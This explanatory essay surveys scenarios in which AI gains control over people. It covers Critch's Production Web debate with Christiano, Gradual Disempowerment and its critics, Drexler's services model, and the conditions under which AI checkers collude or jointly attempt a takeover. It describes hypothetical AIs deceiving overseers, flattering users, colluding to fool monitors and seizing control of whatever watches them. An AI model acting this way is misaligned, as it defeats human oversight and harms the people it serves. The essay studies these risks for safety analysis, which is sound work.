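Christiano objected in the discussion of the post that the story leaves out the most important step. An AI that runs a company as its shareholders want will automate as fully as its rivals, trade with the same partners and produce just as efficiently. It can then give the shareholders the proceeds, or spend them on food and clean air if those become scarce. Competition forces companies to produce, but it doesn't decide what their owners do with the wealth. He asked how the shareholders come to lose everything. He also pointed out that Critch describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

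Critch replied with a story about a company board. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act more often without asking. The AI may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they don't reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law makes that difficult. The company moves away from what its owners value even though the AI follows instructions at every step.

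Christiano answered that this AI is misaligned. If it keeps the board satisfied in the short run while moving further from what the directors really want, it is doing what alignment research is supposed to prevent. An aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading and ask for help avoiding that outcome.

Christiano and Critch were partly disagreeing about what "alignment" means. Christiano cares mainly about whether a system is trying to help its user. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls add up. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This comparison assumes that errors go uncorrected, and Critch doubted that nearly aligned systems would reliably correct themselves.

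They also disagreed about how much it costs to keep human values in a competitive economy. Christiano gave the example of an economy where people on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one person reinvests 95%. He estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, her share falls by only about 31%.

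More generally, if a group's wealth grows at a fraction f of its rivals' rate, and the rivals become G times richer, the group's wealth relative to theirs is multiplied by G^(f − 1). The table uses G = 10,000, and every row after the first is invented.

| The group's growth compared with its rivals' | Relative wealth it keeps |
|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 69% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 75% | 10% |
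| 50% | 1% |

Christiano's view looks right if the only burden people impose is what they consume, but Critch's story is about the time machines spend waiting for human approval. If waiting halves a company's growth, its owners end up with almost nothing. An aligned AI wouldn't have to wait, since it could make money now and ask its owners later what to do with it. Much therefore depends on whether people can trust the AI without frequent checks. One reader suggested that Critch and Christiano might be imagining different checks. A system that needs checks a small team could do in a couple of days may be only slightly misaligned, whereas one whose checks take nearly as much work as the original training was badly misaligned to begin with.

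Critch also argued that if a group within one country cares only about growth, rival countries may copy its methods to keep up. The growth-seeking parts of all these countries would share a simple aim, so they may cooperate more easily than the countries do. Christiano asked how this would work for companies that make the same product in the United States and China. An American company that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would do worse, so competition should eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch thought two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. Critch and Christiano didn't settle the question.

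Carl Shulman objected that governments would intervene. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, and China had more than $14 trillion. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them, the leaders would learn that they were going to die too. Only a few governments would have to agree on a slowdown.

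Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world. By 2024 he was much more worried. He saw a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and he expected most of this to happen between 2030 and 2040.

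As Critch tells it, the Production Web needs both misaligned AI and failed coordination. The companies end up with objectives their owners wouldn't choose, and people don't act together during years of growing unease. Aligned AIs would make coordination much easier, because their owners would get honest warnings early. Good agreements could also make up for imperfect AIs by making it feasible for every company to check them. But the checks have to keep working, and in Christiano's 2021 story they work for years before the AIs take control of whatever monitors them.

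### Gradual Disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

Critch explains why a company that keeps people involved might lose to its competitors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people control them through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work, pay the taxes and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI can do everything that people do, institutions will no longer need people, and people's votes and purchases will lose much of their force.

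For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. People can buy coffee because they earn money, and growers, shippers and shops supply it because people can pay. If AI does most of the work, wages no longer connect what people need to what businesses supply. Wages might rise first, though. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, workers' pay grows in the early years of automation, then collapses before AI has taken over every task. So rising pay wouldn't be good evidence that workers are safe.

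"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits its harm. AI could write, spread and even consume ideas without people, so an idea that was terrible for people could survive. As a small early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became part of later training data, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character with a little prompting.

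States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them, and AI could put every government in a similar position. Officials and police officers can also refuse an order. A government with automated security forces would not face this check, and it could predict protests and stop them before they grew.

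Kulveit and colleagues expect the three losses to make one another worse. Each attempt to fix one relies more on an institution that is also weakening. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but citizens would then depend on the government's payments, and it would no longer depend on their taxes. If people ask the state to protect them from AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what they read. If they try to control the state through more direct democracy, AI's influence on public opinion has more effect on policy.

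It is hard to say who the defector is in this account. No AI has to seek power or disobey anyone. Companies hand over decisions to save money, officials do it to keep up with other countries, and ordinary people turn to AI companions because the companions are patient and always available. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity's control as its collective ability to set and change its own goals, and similarly describes the loss of that control as a gradual build-up of local, often rational decisions to delegate.

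Kulveit and colleagues do not name a point of no return. They argue that the loss could become "effectively irreversible", and list the tipping points among the questions that researchers still have to answer. They do propose things to measure:

| Where | Proposed signs that people are losing influence |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of output, AI's share as a separate category, how many major company decisions AI mostly makes, and how much AI spends unsupervised |
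| Culture | How much popular content AI makes, how common and close relationships with AI are, and how well AI can persuade people or invent ideologies |
| State | How complicated laws are, how much courts, policymakers and security forces use AI, and whether democratic processes still change outcomes |
| Between them | How much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation |

None of the measures has a defined danger level. Some would also be hard to interpret. For example, laws can become more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the hardest question, which is how to tell whether AI is helping people do more or replacing their influence.

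"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AIs can own, and taxing AI revenue more heavily. The paper predicts that these measures will mostly be stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a rule the more it costs them, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind the others.

### The critics: all people, or just most of them?

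Christiano's objection to the Production Web came up again in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers could cheaply build AIs that did what their users wanted. He argued that people could ask those AIs where events were heading and change course if the answer was bad. Shareholders, directors and politicians would have selfish reasons to keep their power, even if they failed to cooperate. Greenblatt didn't mind if AIs made all the decisions, as long as people still chose how to spend the profits.

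The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its writer calls very rough notes. The critic thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. Even if nobody earns a wage, some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AIs earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments can tax them. People with money will also decide which films, news and companions are worth making, so culture can't easily turn against them.

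The critic accepts that most citizens could lose their influence over the state, but finds it hard to explain how the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies would lose theirs. These people could ask truthful AIs for advice, and are few enough to make a deal with each other. The critic guesses that every human losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

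One of the paper's co-authors replied to Greenblatt by questioning how much control powerful people have today. The co-author argued that chief executives and prime ministers get status and money from their positions, but mostly serve the needs of the organisation, such as growth or staying in power. AIs that obey organisations may therefore not obey any person in particular. The co-author imagined a citizen asking an AI how to avoid disempowerment. The AI says that the government needs massive reform, but it offers him mental health advice instead of help with anything that might destabilise the government. It can't give that help because AIs loyal to the state are watching it.

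Another defender of the paper described two teams of people and AIs that compete week by week, with only the stronger team surviving. The first team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The second gives its AI the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicts that the first team will win and that no people will be in charge of it. This model assumes that keeping people in charge reduces a team's power and that falling slightly behind is fatal. The growth table above suggests that a group with a small handicap can survive for a long time if nobody attacks it, so the model is more convincing for wars than for ordinary business.

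Critics and defenders also disagree about what it means for an AI to do what people want. Another reader pointed out that people often want to avoid conflict, keep their beliefs and not think too hard about the future. An AI could follow those preferences closely while people lose control. If so, their unhappiness at the end doesn't prove the AI was misaligned.

The critic also tried to write a stronger version of the scenario and found it more convincing than expected. It has about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and its AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. People get used to letting AIs spend some resources on their own preferences and adopt beliefs that make this seem fine. They buy AIs that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who insist on honest AI use less of it and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Everyone can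 lose influence this way without any AI planning it.

But the critic doubts that such mild misalignment would last. Companies would ask millions of fast AIs to improve alignment. If those AIs were honest enough to help, alignment might keep getting better, but if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be a takeover like those in other scenarios.

The criticism weakens the claim that every human would lose power, but it does much less to reassure the many people who own little and hold no office. If a few owners and officials keep control while everyone else loses it, the defectors are people rather than AIs. In the same discussion, a co-author of the paper said that it should have explained more clearly how gradual disempowerment relates to AI takeover, and that he cares about gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it makes a takeover more likely. He expected legal rights for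 AIs to be the most important change, because the safeguard of human ownership would start to break down first. Laws that let AIs own property would be easy to notice, unlike most of the proposed measures.

### Is there a point after which people cannot recover?

Some gradual scenarios include a sudden event, though Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment doesn't need one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a similar account, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption build up until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. People could date that event, but the decisive change might have come earlier, when society became too fragile to withstand it.

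*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence from having lost it permanently. It rates people's influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. A country under foreign occupation, for example, may score close to 0 and later recover its independence. Anyone who claims that the loss is irreversible must explain why people have no realistic way to regain control.

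*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which institutions could in principle take work back from AI but would no longer choose to because of the cost. For example, hospitals that left diagnosis to AI for 20 years could at first retrain doctors with a few years of effort. Later they would have to rebuild medical schools while AI was already doing the work better and more cheaply, and no hospital would have a good reason to pay for that. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves and how much work people have handed over, and nobody has yet estimated it for a real institution.

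The same work warns that a formal process for objecting to AI decisions can reduce human control further. An agency that appears to take complaints seriously may gain enough public trust to hand even more decisions to AI. The number of complaints or appeals would then be a poor measure of human influence.

The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that people could wait and respond to a slow process as they came to understand it. Military researchers may not be able to do this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over long periods and using forecasting methods to spot the trend earlier, although researchers would first need to define more clearly what they are looking for.

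The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would stay passive for so long. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the strikes, political movements and conflicts that could slow it down or redirect it. He compares people's reaction to AI to a bank run, where customers who believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so he thinks the biggest upheaval could come before AI is powerful enough to replace them.

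## AI as services: Drexler's case that no AI need gain a decisive advantage

Jedlička expects people to push back before AI is strong enough to replace them. They could also use that time to build defences. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that good enough defences could keep a hostile AI from ever having a chance to win. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and several sections reply directly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

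Drexler agrees with Bostrom that superintelligent agents could be dangerous, and he thinks people will probably build them unless somebody prevents it. But in Bostrom's story, the first superintelligence faces people who have nothing comparable, while Drexler thinks people could already have superintelligent tools by then.

### General ability without a general agent

Drexler starts from how developers make AI today. They do research, which consists of many separate technical tasks, and the systems they produce do tasks for somebody. He calls these tasks services. A typical service delivers a limited result in a limited time with limited resources. His route from there to superintelligence is short:

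1. As AI improves, it will automate more and more of the tasks that people do.
2. AI research consists of such tasks.
3. AI will therefore automate more and more of AI research, and progress will speed up.

In an earlier talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that AI systems could already design some neural networks better than human experts. He also said that a senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings for training a network would need human judgement, and that DeepMind then published a paper on a system that did it better than people.

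Drexler expects this to lead to comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, a collection of systems that together can do almost any task, including making new systems. Suppose a port wants software to inspect ships' hulls. A development service asks the port what it needs, suggests designs, builds and tests one, and monitors it in use. The inspection software doesn't need to be able to build AI, and the development service doesn't need to run the port. Together the services may be as capable as any general superintelligence, though no single system can do everything.

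In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does the AI research and has lasting aims of its own. In Drexler's account, separate systems suggest ideas, train models and test the results. Better tools help developers make still better tools, without any system having to rebuild itself.

Drexler's favourite example of a safe superintelligent service is translation. A translator that knew all of history, chemistry and psychology would produce better translations, but it would only turn one text into another. If developers trained it for quality and efficiency, it would spend its computing power on translating. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's own claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If so, a very intelligent AI can have a small goal that ends when the job does, and such an AI gains nothing from grabbing resources or avoiding shutdown.

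Drexler accepts that some services need agents. A self-driving car plans and acts in the world, but its task ends when the passenger gets out. He rejects the idea that progress requires a self-modifying general agent with open-ended goals. He argues that such an agent would do little that services couldn't, so companies and armies would have little practical reason to build one. This is one of the weaker parts of the argument, because he admits that curiosity and old ambitions will push people towards general agents anyway, and that no clear line separates these agents from safe services.

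### Superpowers and great capabilities

Bostrom lists several abilities that could let an AI take over, including hacking, strategic planning, social manipulation and developing new technology. He says an AI has a "superpower" in one of these only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so at most one AI can have a particular superpower at any time. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that only has to be enormous by present standards.

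Suppose we could score everyone's skill at attacking and defending computers on one scale. An AI that scores 1,000 has a superpower if the rest of the world scores 50. If others have spent years using AI to improve their security and now score 20,000, the same AI has only a supercapability. So we can't tell when a decisive defection moment will come by testing the AI alone. In Part II of Christiano's "What failure looks like", society can reach that moment without any change in its AIs because it has come to depend on them. Drexler adds that society can also delay it.

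Comparing an AI with the rest of the world on a single capability score makes defense look easier than it is. An attacker may need only one gap that defenders failed to close. The rest of the world's combined ability also matters only if it acts together, and rival governments may not. An AI might be able to defeat them one at a time long before it could defeat them all at once.

Drexler doesn't claim that superpowers are impossible. Automated research could put the leading developer far ahead of the next, and the leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage. He says that automated research is compatible with many competing groups or with one dominant group, which might pull ahead by keeping its best tools to itself. His model therefore doesn't rule out a lead like OpenBrain's. If one company had by far the best services, and those services did only what it asked, the company's owners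 could take over, in which case the defectors would be people rather than AIs.

### Building the defences first

Drexler's main argument has two steps. First, anybody who can build a superintelligent agent could use the same technology, with less trouble, to provide superintelligent services. Such services therefore "will (or readily could)" come first. Second, people can use them to prepare before any hostile agent exists to interfere. A civilisation that took the danger seriously could put enormous resources into this. He proposes four measures:

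1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defences. The simulations favour the attackers by assuming that they have better methods than anyone has yet found, while the defenders get far more equipment and computing power. A defence that wins under these conditions has a wide safety margin.
2. People put the winning defences in place early, with more resources than they expect to need.
3. People keep watch over physical capabilities, so that they know the most that any untrusted group or AI could do.
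4. They use protective measures strong enough to stop a threat, but no more intrusive than necessary.

The third measure partly avoids the testing problem from the first section. The townspeople don't need to know what Bob would do with an army, because they make sure he never gets one. An AI may hide its aims, but a drone factory would be harder to hide. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* is similar, though he relies on many separate defenders improving as the danger grows, while Drexler wants strong defences in place before the danger arrives.

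This works less well for software, which an attacker can copy without building anything. Drexler points out that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of important security properties. In his later article series, *AI Prospects*, he expects AI to make provably secure software at scale. But a proof covers only what its designers chose to prove, and an attacker can still deceive the person who holds the password.

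The security services could themselves be dangerous. In Drexler's plan they can have arbitrarily large advantages over everybody they guard against, so whoever controls them could probably control the world. He wants them to be impartial and truly defensive. He also says his plan doesn't depend on aligning a general agent, because the security services would be many systems with limited tasks. But somebody has to check that they stay limited. Consensus-1, in the 2026 variant of *AI 2027*, also enforces a peace, and the people under it can't inspect its design. It's also impossible to test a defence against a real superintelligent attacker until one exists.

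Drexler compares his plan with a single AI that has good values and runs the world. He thinks people would never agree on those values or trust the AI with them, and that powerful countries would attack anyone who tried to install it. Security would require less agreement, but countries would still have to decide who runs it. He says his account sketches a goal without explaining how to reach it, and he sets aside most political questions.

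So a decisive defection moment never comes in Drexler's world if all of these hold:

- Powerful services arrive before powerful agents with aims of their own.
- No group gets so far ahead that nobody else's services can match its own.
- People spend heavily on defence before they have suffered a major attack.
- The security systems stay within their tasks, and no faction captures them.
- The defences keep improving as new AIs get stronger.

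The first is a prediction about technology, and the next three depend at least partly on what people choose to do. The last has no end date, so people can't prepare once and then stop.

### The risks Drexler concedes

Drexler describes dangers in his own model. The same services that could defend people could also build a general agent with open-ended goals, which might threaten humanity's survival. Criminals and hostile governments could use the services too. Legitimate services could disrupt jobs, privacy and military security, and companies could sell harmful, addictive products. Drexler thinks this last problem may be impossible to solve fully, because customers want the products. The problem resembles the gradual loss of influence described in the previous section more than a takeover.

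He is also unsure whether connected services would remain a mere collection or start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, much as the companies in Critch's Production Web do. He thinks researchers need to study when this could happen.

A careless developer could get there more directly by giving a learning system access to the internet and rewarding it for moving money into an account. The system might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make it fall. Making money has no natural end as a task, and almost any kind of power helps with it, even though it sounds like a service. Drexler blames human choices for this sort of disaster. In 2018 he said he worried less about whether companies could align their AI than about whether the companies' goals were good for everyone else.

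### Would people keep the important decisions?

Even in a well-defended world, people could hand control to AI, as the board does in Critch's story when it tells its automated chief executive to stop asking. Drexler doubts that competition would force leaders to do this. A missile defence system or a trading program has to react faster than a person can, so people will let software make such tactical decisions. Strategy unfolds more slowly, and choosing well matters more than choosing quickly. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it includes swift counterstrikes. People can decide in advance how the machines should respond and change the plan later.

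An AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options. In the 2018 talk, Drexler imagined a military commander choosing among plans that differ in how much they damage enemy forces, how many civilians they kill, and how they affect international opinion. The AI doesn't have to guess how she would weigh these effects. If she has no time to think, she can choose by instinct, since all the options should be good. Letting the AI decide would gain her little, and it might choose something she wouldn't want. Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them.

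This is a good answer to part of Critch's argument. Critch worries that a company that waits for human approval will fall far behind, but people might need only minutes to choose from a short list. Drexler's case also fits the view of critics of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who doubt that the most powerful people would give up their power, though it has much less bearing on everyone else.

Drexler's case is weaker on whether a leader's choice among options would mean anything. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials have the authority to refuse Agent-5's advice, but they accept nearly all of it. Whoever writes the list of options can decide the outcome by leaving something off. Drexler replies that developers can train an adviser to predict what would follow from each option, without rewarding it for the client's approval. He admits that competition may still favour advisers whose messages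 are appealing. A leader could get several independent systems to criticise the list, which helps if they don't cooperate against her. Drexler thinks developers can prevent such cooperation by giving the systems different knowledge and roles.

The line between tactics and strategy could also move. At Agent-4's speed in *AI 2027*, an excellent plan could become useless within a month. Drexler thinks leaders will rarely need to rethink a strategy at superhuman speed, particularly if they have had superintelligent advice for some time. So this argument also relies on people preparing early.

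### Did AI become services or general agents?

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, says the report missed the importance of foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses. The essay recounts an earlier reading of Drexler in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. But by 2023, one model could translate, write code and answer medical questions.

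Drexler reviewed the report that year. He said language models were very different from anything he had expected, but he thought the basic idea of services still fitted. Developers take a general model and specialise it through further training or written instructions, so general ability makes it easier to fill narrow roles. He conceded that language models considerably weaken his argument that packing every ability into a single system adds needless complexity. He also thought general agents looked easier to build than before, and that people would probably build them even if services made them less valuable. A language model can already play the part of an AI that plans to conquer the world if a user asks it to. He still expected the main threat to come from people who were reckless, malicious or hungry for power.

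*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system. A participant in the discussion of the essay thought that events were moving the other way, and argued that millions of copies of ChatGPT are hardly a society. The copies share the same values and memories and get the same updates, so factions have nothing to form around. The participant added that Drexler had expected a market of separate tools, but three big laboratories had built three big models. In the participant's view, companies sold these models as services for business reasons and were already moving towards agents.

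The participant preferred a story that Yudkowsky posted in 2017. In it, a laboratory catches its AI misbehaving several times and patches each problem until a hidden plan gets through. China and Russia have stolen an earlier version, so the laboratory doesn't want to slow down. This is close to the plot of *AI 2027*.

The essay conceded that identical copies count against Drexler's model, but argued that GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies didn't work together towards any long-term goal. Instructions could also change how each copy behaved. If a later model did take over, the essay predicted that millions of copies would form a coalition rather than a single agent. The disagreement is partly about what counts as one AI, and observations in 2023 couldn't settle whether capable copies would act together.

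Another participant said the order of events matters for safety. In Drexler's world, the economy is always slightly more advanced than anything a general AI could produce alone, so a rogue system finds few easy gains. This protection is weaker if a general model arrives first and most businesses haven't yet worked out how to use it. A third asked who would find work for a general model. It could be the model itself, the company that built it, or, as Drexler assumed, thousands of other businesses. If the model chooses its own work, it is much closer to the agent he thought people didn't need.

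Yudkowsky's co-author Soares doubts that dividing the work could solve the problem. He told Drexler that either the separate services would lack the core of intelligence and make little difference, or one of them would become general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. Translation doesn't answer this objection, because it is an easy task to limit. A service that invents weapons or designs better AI would be a harder test, because it has to plan and cope with surprises.

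Drexler has kept to his main idea in his later writing. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as a resource and argues that people can direct superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without agents that have their own agendas. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* notes that he strongly dislikes talk of "the AI" as a single agent but that he doesn't think agents are impossible.

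The agents that companies use in 2026 partly support each view. People mostly give them specific, finite jobs, as Drexler expected, but the agents run on a small number of general models. In the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, OpenAI had given its agents only a test to complete, which is evidence that a limited task doesn't always keep an agent within limits. Drexler could fairly reply that he warned about systems with too much access and too few checks. But the hack weakens his hope that developers will keep services bounded simply because bounded services work better.

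### What would show that people have prepared?

Drexler doesn't say how to tell whether a world is ready. Each of his four measures suggests some evidence to look for:

| Measure | Evidence that people have done it | Evidence that they haven't |
|---|---|---|
| Contests between attackers and defenders | Defences hold against simulated AIs much stronger than any in use, and outsiders can check the results | Real attackers succeed with methods that nobody had tested |
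| Early defences | Hospitals, power companies and laboratories have secure systems before developers release a stronger model | Attackers get new abilities first, and defenders spend months catching up |
| Watching physical capabilities | Inspectors can say how many chips, robots and biological laboratories each group could use | Large amounts of computing power are unaccounted for |
| Protective measures | Surprise drills show that staff can isolate a hostile system and keep essential services running | Staff need the suspect AI's help to contain it |

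The evidence in 2026 mostly suggests a lack of preparation. The Hugging Face hack counts against the first two measures, at least for that company's systems. On the third, *AI 2040* calls for the United States and China to locate all existing AI chips, which implies that they don't already know where all the chips are. In December 2024 Drexler was still writing about the need to prepare for a change of national strategy. None of this proves that defences would fail everywhere, and governments may keep some of their best ones secret.

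A successful drill is better evidence of readiness than a year without a serious attack, but only for attackers about as strong as the simulated ones. People would have to repeat the drill before each new generation of AI, and the defenders would need to win by a wide enough margin that a mistake in the simulation wouldn't matter.

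## Whether separate AIs would act together or check one another

A drill against a simulated attacker assumes that the defending AIs stay on people's side. The scenarios differ on whether they would. In Christiano's sudden break, many systems turn on people at about the same time. *AI 2027* and its 2026 variant depend on rival AIs being able to strike deals with one another. Drexler's world stays safe only if the AIs that check one another's work don't collude, that is, secretly work together to deceive the people they serve. AIs can also act together without colluding, as in Carlsmith's cases where their behavior is correlated.

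### Drexler's conditions for collusion

Drexler discusses collusion because it is the usual objection to one of his proposals. Suppose people have several superintelligent systems that answer questions, and trust none of them. They could ask one system to design a secure power grid and ask the others to find flaws in the design. The objection is that the systems would cover for one another. He replies that this depends on five conditions, which people can largely choose:

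| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few have to agree | Many have to agree |
| Refusals | The plot works even if some refuse | One refusal can ruin it |
| Similarity | They share histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Decisions | They decide repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once, mostly unseen |
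| Common knowledge | Everyone knows all this, and knows that the others know it | Systems lack many of the relevant facts |

He argues that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. The power company would want several different systems to propose competing designs, and several critics to look for faults, any of which could expose a deception. It could use fixed copies that don't remember earlier problems, and give each copy only the information its task requires. Under these conditions, adding more untrusted systems can make the final answer safer.

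Drexler also considers a worst case in which each superintelligence infers from very little evidence that others like it exist, and decides to collude with them without any contact. He answers that systems this capable would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including judges and competitors, and would see that deception is risky. This answer depends on the systems really being different. The whole argument also assumes that people can control what information the systems receive, which is easier for a program that answers one question than for an agent that works for days on shared computers.

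The scenarios differ a good deal on these conditions:

| Scenario | What helps the AIs act together | What gets in their way |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, inside OpenBrain | Agent-4's copies share memory and aims | Researchers can isolate the copies and compare their answers |
| *AI 2027*, between the superpowers | Only two AIs have to agree | They have different aims, and either could expose the other |
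| The 2026 variant | Agent-4 and Deep-1 work side by side at DeepCent | Elara-3 reports their offer to the White House |
| Christiano's sudden break | Not every system has to join, and all of them can see the crisis | The systems have different makers and jobs |
| Drexler's services | Developers may build many services on one model | Critics have different information and opposing tasks |

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers catch Agent-4 by questioning isolated copies, which is close to Drexler's method. In the race ending, nobody isolates the copies, and 300,000 of them act together as easily as a single system would. So the number of distinct systems may matter more than the total number.

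Critch's production web and gradual disempowerment barely appear in this comparison because neither needs AIs to collude. An honest critic might therefore not stop them. AIs that check one another may even leave people worse off. In the reply to Greenblatt, for example, AIs loyal to the state stop another AI from helping a citizen.

### Do the most powerful AIs have the most to lose?

In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned why influence-seeking systems would want a catastrophe. The most influential systems have the most to lose from one, so he expected them to police each other and strengthen whatever prevents catastrophes. He compared them to world leaders. If every world leader launched a coup at once, humanity might already be unable to recover, but he thought this unlikely unless the leaders had strong ways to coordinate and to hold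 one another to their promises afterwards.

Wei Dai, another participant, answered that a catastrophe could still be the faster or safer route to more power. A system may expect people to organise eventually and take back their influence. It may be able to seize a lot of human property in the chaos, or people may give it more power because they need its help with the disaster. He doubted that this would take strong coordination. During the Warlord Era in early twentieth-century China, many military commanders became warlords in what he called a correlated "military commander failure". He thought today's leaders, particularly in rich democracies, refrain from coups mainly because they wouldn't gain anything they value more than the power they already have.

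The warlords also fought one another, and China later had a central government again. The example is therefore better evidence that many commanders can break away at about the same time than that nobody can undo the damage, and Christiano's scenario depends on both.

Ngo then narrowed his objection. He said the key question was whether a group of systems that could cause a catastrophe, and would likely gain from it, would coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system were about as powerful as a company is now, but fairly easy if each were as powerful as a country. By that test, the deal in *AI 2027* is easy, since each AI has a superpower behind it. Christiano's break is harder if it has to start among thousands of automated firms and offices.

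Dai asked whether Ngo expected the AIs to cross this threshold eventually if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo said they probably would, but he was quite uncertain. It would depend, among other things, on whether attack is easier than defence, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, how willing the others are to gamble, and what rules they set up among themselves. Dai also pointed out that influence-seeking systems might never "rock the boat" because they expect to control most of the universe anyway, which he considered almost as bad. In that case a decisive defection moment could pass without any visible sign, because the AIs would gain little by defecting.

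In one comment, Dai suggested that AIs could avoid many of the difficulties people face when they cooperate, for example by merging their goals or becoming copies of one another, which would leave few separate actors. In another, Carl Shulman instead imagined AIs taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control. AI-controlled and human-controlled states might then coexist if the powers are closely balanced.

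### Ten systems, of which six are enough

Suppose a takeover succeeds if at least 6 of 10 equally powerful AIs attempt it, and each attempts it with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the number of attempts follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of success is

P(at least 6) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k), summed from k = 6 to 10 ≈ 0.047

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k systems out of 10. If all ten are copies that always decide alike, they all attempt it or none does, and the chance is 0.3. Similarity makes success more than six times as likely, although no single AI has become more dangerous.

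This can happen even if the AIs aren't copies. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a crisis, and each AI makes the attempt with probability 0.9 in a crisis and 0.1 otherwise. Each AI still decides separately, and the overall probability that it makes the attempt is still 0.3.

| How the ten decide | Chance that six or more try | Chance that some try, but too few |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.047 | 0.92 |
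| Independently, but a crisis affects them all | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| As identical copies | 0.30 | 0 |

Independent AIs usually produce a failed attempt, which people can learn from. Copies never do.

Drexler's condition about numbers also applies here. Suppose success takes 60 of 100 AIs and each makes the attempt with probability 0.3. If the AIs are independent, their chance of success is below one in a hundred million, but if they are identical copies that all act alike, it is 0.3. Similarity doesn't always help the AIs. If success takes six of ten and each makes the attempt with probability 0.7, independent AIs succeed about 85% of the time and copies only 70%, because all the copies stay loyal the other 30% of the time.

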